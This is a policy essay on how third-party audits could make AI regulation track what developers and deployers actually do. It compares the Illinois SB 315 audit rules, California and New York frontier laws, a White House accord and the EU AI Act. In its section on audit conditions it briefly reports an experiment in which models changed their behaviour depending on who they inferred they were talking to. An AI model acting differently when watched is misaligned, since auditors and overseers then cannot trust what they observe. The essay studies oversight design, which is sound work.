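# How third-party audits can make AI regulation track what developers and deployers actually do

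## What a third-party AI audit is and what it must get right

A third-party AI audit is a structured examination in which an outside body gathers evidence and judges whether a company's claims about its AI are true, or whether its systems and conduct meet a stated rule. The company being audited, called the auditee, may be a developer, which builds an AI model or system, or a deployer, which uses one, such as an employer that screens job applicants with AI software.

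Outside audits are long established in finance, food and aviation, but in AI they are recent and mostly voluntary. In early December 2026 the White House published a pledge by six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that will require annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

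### Why a regulator needs an auditor

Suppose a law requires developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. The developer's servers hold the test results, the record of which version the staff tested, and the messages in which they argued about what the results meant. A regulator who reads the published summary learns only what the company chose to write. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some models never reach the public because the developer uses them only in-house. Full publication would not solve the problem, since some of the detail would help attackers or competitors and much of it takes an expert to interpret.

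California built its frontier AI law, SB 53, around this dependence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which used the tobacco industry as a cautionary example. In a passage quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the California report says that "companies can distort public understanding despite available evidence" and that independent verification is therefore necessary.

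Regulators sometimes audit AI systems themselves, but they have too few people who could do it well. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Outsider Oversight* that the US Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to manufacturers' own benchmarks when it assessed medical devices that use AI. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors can pay higher salaries and grow faster than a government office.

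A third-party audit adds an auditor to the relationship between the regulator and the audited company. The regulator sets or adopts the rule and can punish a breach, while the company has the evidence. The auditor examines that evidence under a duty of confidentiality and reports a conclusion that people who never saw the evidence can use. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and giving everyone else a summary or a redacted version.

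This arrangement shifts trust from the company to the auditor, which is an improvement only if the auditor deserves it more. Much therefore depends on who appoints the auditor, and practice varies. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, member states designate the "notified bodies" that assess certain high-risk systems. Under the White House pledge, companies hire their own auditors.

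### Audit, evaluation, verification and certification

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people often use terms such as audit, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and that the terms risk losing their meaning. An example helps to separate them. A vendor develops a tool that scores job applicants, and an employer deploys it to decide who gets an interview. In one month (the figures are invented), the tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women.

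An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Here it shows that 40% of men and 30% of women are selected, a ratio of 0.75. The evaluation does not have to determine whether that ratio is acceptable or whether anyone at the company has noticed it.

Verification determines whether a particular claim is true. If the vendor claims in its brochure a ratio of at least 0.9, and a checker recalculates it from the employer's logs and gets 0.75, the claim is false. But the value of verification depends on the claim. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only that it "thought about safety" before deployment. A checker could confirm that claim but would learn almost nothing from doing so.

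ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for obtaining evidence and assessing how far the auditee fulfils specified requirements (reproduced in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). The auditor therefore starts from an audit criterion, which is the rule, standard or claim against which to judge the evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 provides one for hiring tools. According to *Pramana* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates ten business days ahead, and the city's rule defines the audit as a comparison of selection rates across protected categories.

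An auditor applying a broader criterion to the same tool would also check whether the logs are complete, whether they came from the version now in use, and whether recruiters follow the scores or override them. The work would include evaluations and verifications, and the auditor would have to give a reasoned conclusion about whether the auditee meets the requirement. The assurance level is how much confidence that conclusion deserves, and it rises with the auditor's access and effort.

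In certification, a third party formally states that something meets specified requirements. A laboratory's test report is not a certificate, though it may support one. A vendor's own statement that its product meets the requirements is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. A product certificate would cover the scoring tool, while a management-system certificate would cover the vendor's procedures. A vendor could hold a valid management-system certificate while selling a tool with a ratio of 0.75, if the standard required it to monitor disparities but set no limit on them. This distinction already matters in practice for AI, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets out who may audit and certify AI management systems.

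### First, second and third parties

NIST, the US standards agency, sorts checks by who carries them out. Generally, the first party is the supplier and the second is the purchaser or user. The third is an independent body. In the hiring example, the vendor's engineers make a first-party check when they test the tool before sale. The employer makes a second-party check when it tries the tool on old applications before signing the contract. An outside firm makes a third-party check when it examines the tool for bias.

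First-party audits can catch real problems. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and organisations in the auditing field, reports that Amazon abandoned a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But companies seldom publish such reviews, and outsiders rarely learn whether anyone acted on them.

Researchers disagree about whether an outside firm that the company pays counts as a third-party auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* classes such a firm as a second party and reserves "third party" for people with no contract with the company. Its leading example is ProPublica, whose investigative journalists analysed a score that courts used to predict reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Raji and colleagues instead define a third-party auditor as an ostensibly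 independent body that someone engages to do the audit, usually with set standards to apply. They consider work like ProPublica's valuable but not conventionally an audit. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire would be third parties under this definition but second parties under the first. The broader usage, which includes paid auditors, fits the laws and pledges now being considered, but it obscures the important difference between auditors whom the company pays and those who have no contract with it.

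Two hiring-tool vendors drew criticism over audits they commissioned. The company pymetrics let outside researchers, working as its contractors, examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. When pymetrics then advertised a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter that it had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read the company's documents and interviewed people inside and outside it. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

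ProPublica had none of these entanglements, since it never asked the vendor's permission. An outside auditor can choose its question and publish what it likes, but it has to work with whatever data it can get from outside, whereas pymetrics' contractors read the code. Contracted auditors tend to have better access but less independence, and most of the design problems in AI auditing come from trying to get both access and independence.

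### Six conditions

For an audit to tell a regulator what a company does, and for that knowledge to make a difference, six things have to be true:

1. The criterion captures the aim of the rule.
2. The duty reaches the right companies.
3. The auditor reports truthfully.
4. The auditor can see the evidence.
5. What the auditor examined matches what is in use, and goes on matching it.
6. A finding changes conduct.

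The list is close to one that Raji and colleagues drew from audits in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. They compared how each field handles scope, independence, access, professional standards and action after the audit. The match between the system examined and the system in use is a separate item here because software changes so easily.

Careful testing can't achieve an audit's goal if the criteria leave out a relevant risk. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard meant to stop coffee pots from electrocuting people that covers the cord but not the heating element. The same problem has occurred in AI testing. Although NIST is a public body and had no stake in the products, it regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore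 missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

An audit law with a good criterion can still fail if it covers too little. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that New York's hiring-tool law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Lawmakers must also decide which company in the supply chain should be accountable. New York puts the duty on the employer, although the vendor has the code. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs sued the vendor as an agent of its customers, and *Pramana* reports that the court conditionally certified a nationwide age-discrimination action.

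Truthful reporting and access are the two conditions most people think of first. An auditor who depends on the auditee for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and even an honest auditor may see too little. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which is only the ability to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Raji and colleagues found that every established audit system they surveyed had some mechanism for accessing confidential information, and that outside scrutiny of AI lacked one.

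An audit must also reflect the system that is actually in use. Volkswagen's cars ran software that behaved differently under emissions tests than on the road, and in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) consider the same deception equally possible in machine learning. A system can also behave differently under audit without the company intending it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) reports an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models changed their behaviour depending on who they inferred they were talking to, though the effects were small on average. Companies also update their products, and Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

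It also matters whether an audit tests the model alone or the whole system in which it is used. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, borrow from aerospace the principle that system-level faults call for system-level tests. For example, a hiring model that appears fair in the vendor's tests may be unfair once an employer sets its own pass mark.

Bogen observes that nearly all the stated goals of AI assessment depend on it prompting institutions to reduce the risks it uncovers, but that people disagree widely about what would make institutions act. Amazon dropped its algorithm, but a company could also read an audit report and change nothing.

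### An illustrative sum

Suppose that a breach gets found and corrected only when all six conditions hold, that each holds 90% of the time, and that they hold or fail independently of one another. The chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

So a regime in which each condition holds 90% of the time still misses, or fails to correct, nearly half of all breaches. The 90% is an invented figure that illustrates how quickly the overall success rate falls when several conditions must all hold. If each holds 80% of the time, the regime corrects only 26% of breaches. For the regime to correct nine breaches in ten, each condition would have to hold a little over 98% of the time.

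The calculation also shows which improvements help most. If access holds only half the time and the other five conditions each hold 90% of the time, the chance that all six hold is about 30%. Making the auditor perfectly honest raises that to 33%, while raising access to 90% brings it to 53%.

The shakiest assumption behind the 53% figure is that the conditions fail independently. If each of the six conditions fails in ten of 100 breaches, the regime corrects 90 breaches when all the failures fall on the same ten, and 40 when no failures overlap. Real failures probably cluster, because one company often influences several conditions at once. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

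Clustering makes the average look better than 53%, but I would not take much comfort from it.

The breaches that auditors miss would be concentrated at the companies most determined to hide them, and may well be the worst ones. A second auditor helps less than one might hope, because the two may miss the same breaches. Two auditors who each miss one breach in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their errors were unrelated, but if both work from the same incomplete log, they may still miss one in ten. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* makes the general point that a set of checks can provide less independent information than their number suggests.

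The sum also leaves out deterrence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier, and the 53% does not include breaches prevented this way.

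## What current laws and agreements require of auditors

No American law yet requires frontier developers to open their safety work to an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in 2028. A pledge six companies made to the White House should bring auditors in sooner, but it is not binding. The EU regulates many more kinds of AI than any US state, but it lets most developers assess themselves.

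### Whom the Illinois law covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the act's annual audit a significant step beyond the earlier laws of California and New York. The audit clause, Section 10(d), applies only to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

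A developer cannot easily avoid the compute or revenue threshold by splitting up its training or its business. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (invented figures) has crossed the compute threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A laboratory with revenues of $300 million whose parent company earns another $300 million has crossed the revenue threshold. The law also reaches companies outside Illinois. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary notes that it applies even if only part of the developing, deploying or operating happens in the state.

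The Act places no audit duty on deployers, whatever their size, unless they also train frontier models. An employer that only uses a chatbot built on such a model to screen job applicants therefore does not need an audit under the Act. An auditor under the Act would not check whether the screening was fair either, because the law is about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

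The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large frontier developers must begin filing a yearly statement of their owners and contacts. The duties to publish a safety framework (a document explaining how the developer assesses and limits severe risks) and to be audited begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 date gives people in AI safety roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will need.

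From then on, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire a firm in January 2028 and still have no report to publish at the end of that year.

### What the Illinois auditor has to check

The auditor assesses compliance with Section 10 of the Act. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models in-house. With each new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading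 statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, so the auditor checks the company's statements as well as its conduct.

Some of the Act's other duties lie outside Section 10. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, under Section 15, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers, under Section 20. An auditor who keeps strictly to the clause would check whether the framework describes a way of identifying and responding to incidents, and whether the company follows it, but would not have to check that every reportable incident reached the state on time. The Act's audit requirement is broader, however, for federal rules that could replace its own. Section 17 lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard, and one condition is that the standard require independent audits of risk assessment and of incident reporting.

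The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. In financial auditing, the quoted phrase refers to a settled body of rules, but frontier AI has no equally settled rules. The Act doesn't name a standard or assign an agency to approve auditors. In practice, the developer will decide whether a firm is competent, though the Attorney General may later disagree.

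Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any part of the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, under the same auditee-pays model used for company accounts. The Act does not define "financial interest", expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, or limit how many years in a row a developer may keep the same firm. Its main safeguard against subtler conflicts is a requirement that the report disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit and how the firm manages them.

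Under the Illinois Act, the developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. The clause does not mention running tests on a model, so an auditor who wants to repeat a safety test will have to argue that doing so is reasonably necessary.

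According to The X Radio, late amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Anthropic. Anthropic therefore had a say in the terms of audits it will undergo. That isn't unusual in lawmaking, and Anthropic knows better than most what an auditor could realistically see, but it is a reason to read the security protocols with some care.

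### Who reads the report, and what a breach costs

The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If the developer has deviated materially, the report must explain how and why and give any recommendations for improvement. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. To let readers judge the audit, the report must disclose its methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved, and their conflicts of interest. A lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results.

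This report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow.

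State officials may see no more of the audit report than the public does. The Act lets the agency and the Attorney General see the report on request, but "with redactions" made on the same grounds as for publication. But it also exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to hold one sometimes. An Attorney General who suspected that the redactions hid a breach would presumably have to demand the full text in an investigation or a lawsuit. That text should still exist, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

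The Illinois official who decides whether to sue will usually work from a version of the audit report that the potential defendant has edited. This is weaker than the arrangement Brundage and colleagues propose, in which a regulator would in some cases receive the full report.

A developer that fails to have the audit done risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act.

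If the auditor finds that the developer departed from its framework, the Attorney General can punish the departure, using the audit as evidence, but an unfavourable audit is not itself a violation. The Act sets no penalty for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. It also sets none for the auditor, so a firm that signed a careless report would risk only damage to its reputation or liability under some other law.

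Supporters mainly argued for acting early. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, quoted by the Illinois Senate Democrats, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The Daily Herald reports that Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar and warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability. Freeman Mathis & Gary report that the audit remained contentious among some industry groups. A more general complaint is that companies will face different rules in every state, and Levi and colleagues describe the law as adding to an emerging patchwork.

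### California and New York: frameworks without an auditor

In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's SB 315 as a close copy of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act in its definitions, thresholds and structure, and sees a common state model forming. A company that already complies in California will find most of the Illinois law familiar. The main exception is the audit requirement, for which Latham & Watkins find no counterpart in California or New York.

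California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. As in Illinois, the state's attorney general enforces the law. According to MultiState, advocates pushed for audit requirements in both states, but neither final law includes them.

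The California law mentions outside assessors only in its disclosure rules for companies. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose with each new model how far third-party evaluators were involved. It could comply by truthfully reporting that they were hardly involved. Illinois has the same two disclosure rules and also provides for someone to check what developers disclose.

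Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model before release for whether it can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test. It has broken the law in California, New York, and Illinois. In California or New York, the attorney general would probably learn of this from an employee or after an incident. In Illinois, an auditor would also ask for the test results as part of a required annual audit. Illinois employees can report to the Attorney General too, which matters if the company gives the auditor incomplete records.

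### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the same six companies that made the December pledge, except that Elon Musk's company appears as xAI instead of SpaceX. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

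1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and in deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

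Large companies already organise their financial controls in much the same way. However, the external auditor would examine controls that the company designed, and the reader named in the fourth layer is the company's own board. The Illinois auditor also works largely from the company's own document, but Illinois law at least prescribes the topics, and the public can see a redacted report.

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some after meeting in early December with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026, according to Stan, each company is to hire its external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

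The companies are to choose their auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors would apply, which is a little strange. The auditors might improve the standards, but an auditor who helped write a standard would find it awkward to judge later whether it was adequate. A company that already knows its auditor can also write standards it expects to pass.

The accord also does not specify who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the accord's wording supports the warning. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would allow a company to commission a narrow technical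 test of one model, which is much less than an examination of whether its controls work. The December pledge refers only to an auditor and does not define the term.

Desai's other example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. The accord does not rule this out. The Illinois law would at least require the firm to describe its methods and disclose its conflicts, but it may also allow the arrangement.

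The agreement is not enforceable. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He also argued against outside inspection on practical grounds, telling reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come in and get into models this complex. That is a fair point about how scarce the expertise is, but the accord's third layer depends on outside inspection.

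Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, though questions remain. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

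The accord's one advantage over Illinois is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, outside auditors will be at work a year before any state requires them, and their first engagements will show what an audit of a frontier developer involves. How much others learn from these audits will depend on whether the companies publish the results, which the accord does not require.

### Proposals in Congress

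Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of SB 315 only if, among other conditions, the federal rule requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal rule would be violating SB 315. The accord is very unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

The main bills in Congress rely more on government evaluators than on private auditors. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The July text lists Representative Jay Obernolte as the sponsor, and Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's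 MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts differ in how far the checking goes. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators paid by the government don't depend on the company for their next contract, which removes the most obvious weakness of the Illinois design. But the government would have to find and keep people who can do the work, which it has struggled to do before.

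OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes third-party audits. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reviewer objects that the blueprint reads as a list of obligations when they really form a sequence, and that the most important ones, including the audits, depend on prerequisites OpenAI does not state. The same criticism applies to Illinois, which wrote its audit requirement before there was an agreed standard for such audits and is counting on one to emerge by 2028.

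None of the three bills is law, and their political prospects are poor. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has dismissed an earlier set of congressional proposals as obsolete. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

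### When the EU requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act (2024) starts from what a system is for. Before putting a "high-risk" system on the market, developers, which the Act calls providers, must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment in each of three cases.

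For most of the uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The vendor of a hiring tool that passed 40% of men and 30% of women would not need an outside assessor to sell it in the EU, whereas New York City requires the employer to commission one.

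The provider of a biometric system, such as one for remote identification or emotion recognition, may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or the European Commission's common specifications. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

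The third case is AI that is, or is part of, a product that other EU laws already require an outside body to approve, such as many medical devices. That body also checks the AI requirements in the same procedure, so the manufacturer does not need a second assessor.

Where a notified body is involved, the provider chooses it from those that member states have designated and pays for its work. The body can have full access to the training, validation and testing data and can run its own tests. If it still cannot reach a conclusion after exhausting other reasonable means, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. It can also refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and must tell the national authority when it does. Without the certificate, the provider can't lawfully sell the system. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide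 annual turnover, whichever is higher, and notified bodies that neglect their own duties face fines on the same scale. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, the 3% alone would be $15 million, fifteen times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the harmonised standards were late. The late standards also affect who does the assessment, because a biometric provider can assess itself only if there are standards to apply.

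Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it and reduce its risks, but the Act does not require an independent audit. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

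The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds detail to the Act's requirements, and companies can use it to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the external tests if they show either that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or that they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. Signatories also commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for research after release, including to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

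These evaluators test models but don't have to judge whether the company followed its own safety framework. The code asks for outside assurance about a company's risk processes only where appropriate. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, would examine the company's conduct but have no express right to test the model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, although it later signed the White House accord.

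(The EU does require yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.)

### The regimes side by side

The federal bills are missing from this table because their terms may still change.

| Regime | Auditee | Criterion | Who picks and pays | Access | Who reads the report | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | The developer; no financial interests or result-based fees | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security protocols | The developer in full; the public and state officials with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
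| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None; large developers publish frameworks | No audit | No auditor | No auditor | No audit report | Civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting duties |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether the company's own controls work | The company; independence undefined | Undefined | An independent committee of the company's board | None |
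| EU AI Act, notified body | Some biometric systems; AI in products that need outside approval | The Act's high-risk requirements | The provider, from bodies that member states designate | Documents and data; the model itself if necessary | The provider; national authorities learn of certificates and refusals | No certificate, no sale; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Most other listed high-risk uses, including hiring | The same requirements | No outside assessor | No outside assessor | Authorities can ask for the provider's documents | The same fines |
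| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Tests of the model's systemic risks | The company appoints the evaluators | Enough to test the model | The EU's AI Office, through the company's model report | None for leaving the code; fines for breaching the Act |

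## What the auditor checks against

Under both the Illinois law and the White House accord, the auditor will check the company largely against a framework or controls that the company designed. If these are too weak, even an honest auditor who sees every document could pass a dangerous company.

### Procedure, claim and outcome

Audit criteria come in three kinds. A procedure criterion is met if the company follows a certain process, a claim criterion if something the company has said is true, and an outcome criterion if the system does not cause the harm the rule exists to prevent.

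Suppose a rule is meant to stop chatbots from helping people make biological weapons. A procedure criterion might require a panel of biologists to test each model before release and a named executive to approve the results. An auditor using a claim criterion might check the company's statement that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. An auditor using an outcome criterion would check whether a novice using the model gets much further towards a weapon than a novice using a search engine.

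Procedures are the easiest of these to audit, because they leave minutes, test logs and signatures. A failed audit is informative, since a company that skipped its tests doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. The public learns less from a pass, because the biologists may have asked poor questions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method for examining both how an organisation builds a system and what the system does. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency. They acknowledge assuming that good processes lead to good outcomes, and say that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

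Checking a company's claims can give an auditor a definite answer, and a false claim may already be illegal. But the company chooses what to claim, so it can leave out its worst weakness, and the 99% it reports may be accurate only for a set of requests that the model happens to handle well.

An outcome criterion is closest to the rule's aim. It works best for harms that are common enough to count, such as unequal selection rates in hiring. An auditor can't wait for a biological attack to find out whether a model is dangerous, so they have to use a substitute that may mislead, perhaps a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks.

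### A weak framework, followed to the letter

A developer's framework might promise to consider biological risks before each major release, consult outside experts where appropriate, and apply proportionate safeguards. Before launching a model, the developer's safety team could meet for half an hour, consider the risks, decide that outside experts are unnecessary, add a standard filter, and record all of this in the minutes. An auditor who read everything would find no departure from the framework and pass the company, even though nobody had tested whether the model could help make a weapon.

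Real frameworks contain more than this, but some of the language is similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 Anthropic policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Because "may" permits the company to seek that input without requiring it, an auditor can't find a breach if the company doesn't.

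The case suggests a general argument against auditing companies on their own frameworks:

1. The public aim of a frontier AI law is to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.
2. An audit against a company's framework shows only whether the company did what the framework says.
3. The company writes the framework and can rewrite it.
4. The company can therefore choose commitments that it can keep without lowering the risk.
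5. So a pass does not show that the risk is low, and the audit cannot serve the public aim.

The first premise omits that California's SB 53 is also meant to generate evidence for future policy, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A reliable report that a company is faithfully following a weak framework would be useful evidence. The second premise is a little too narrow for Illinois, where the auditor also assesses internal controls and checks the company's public statements.

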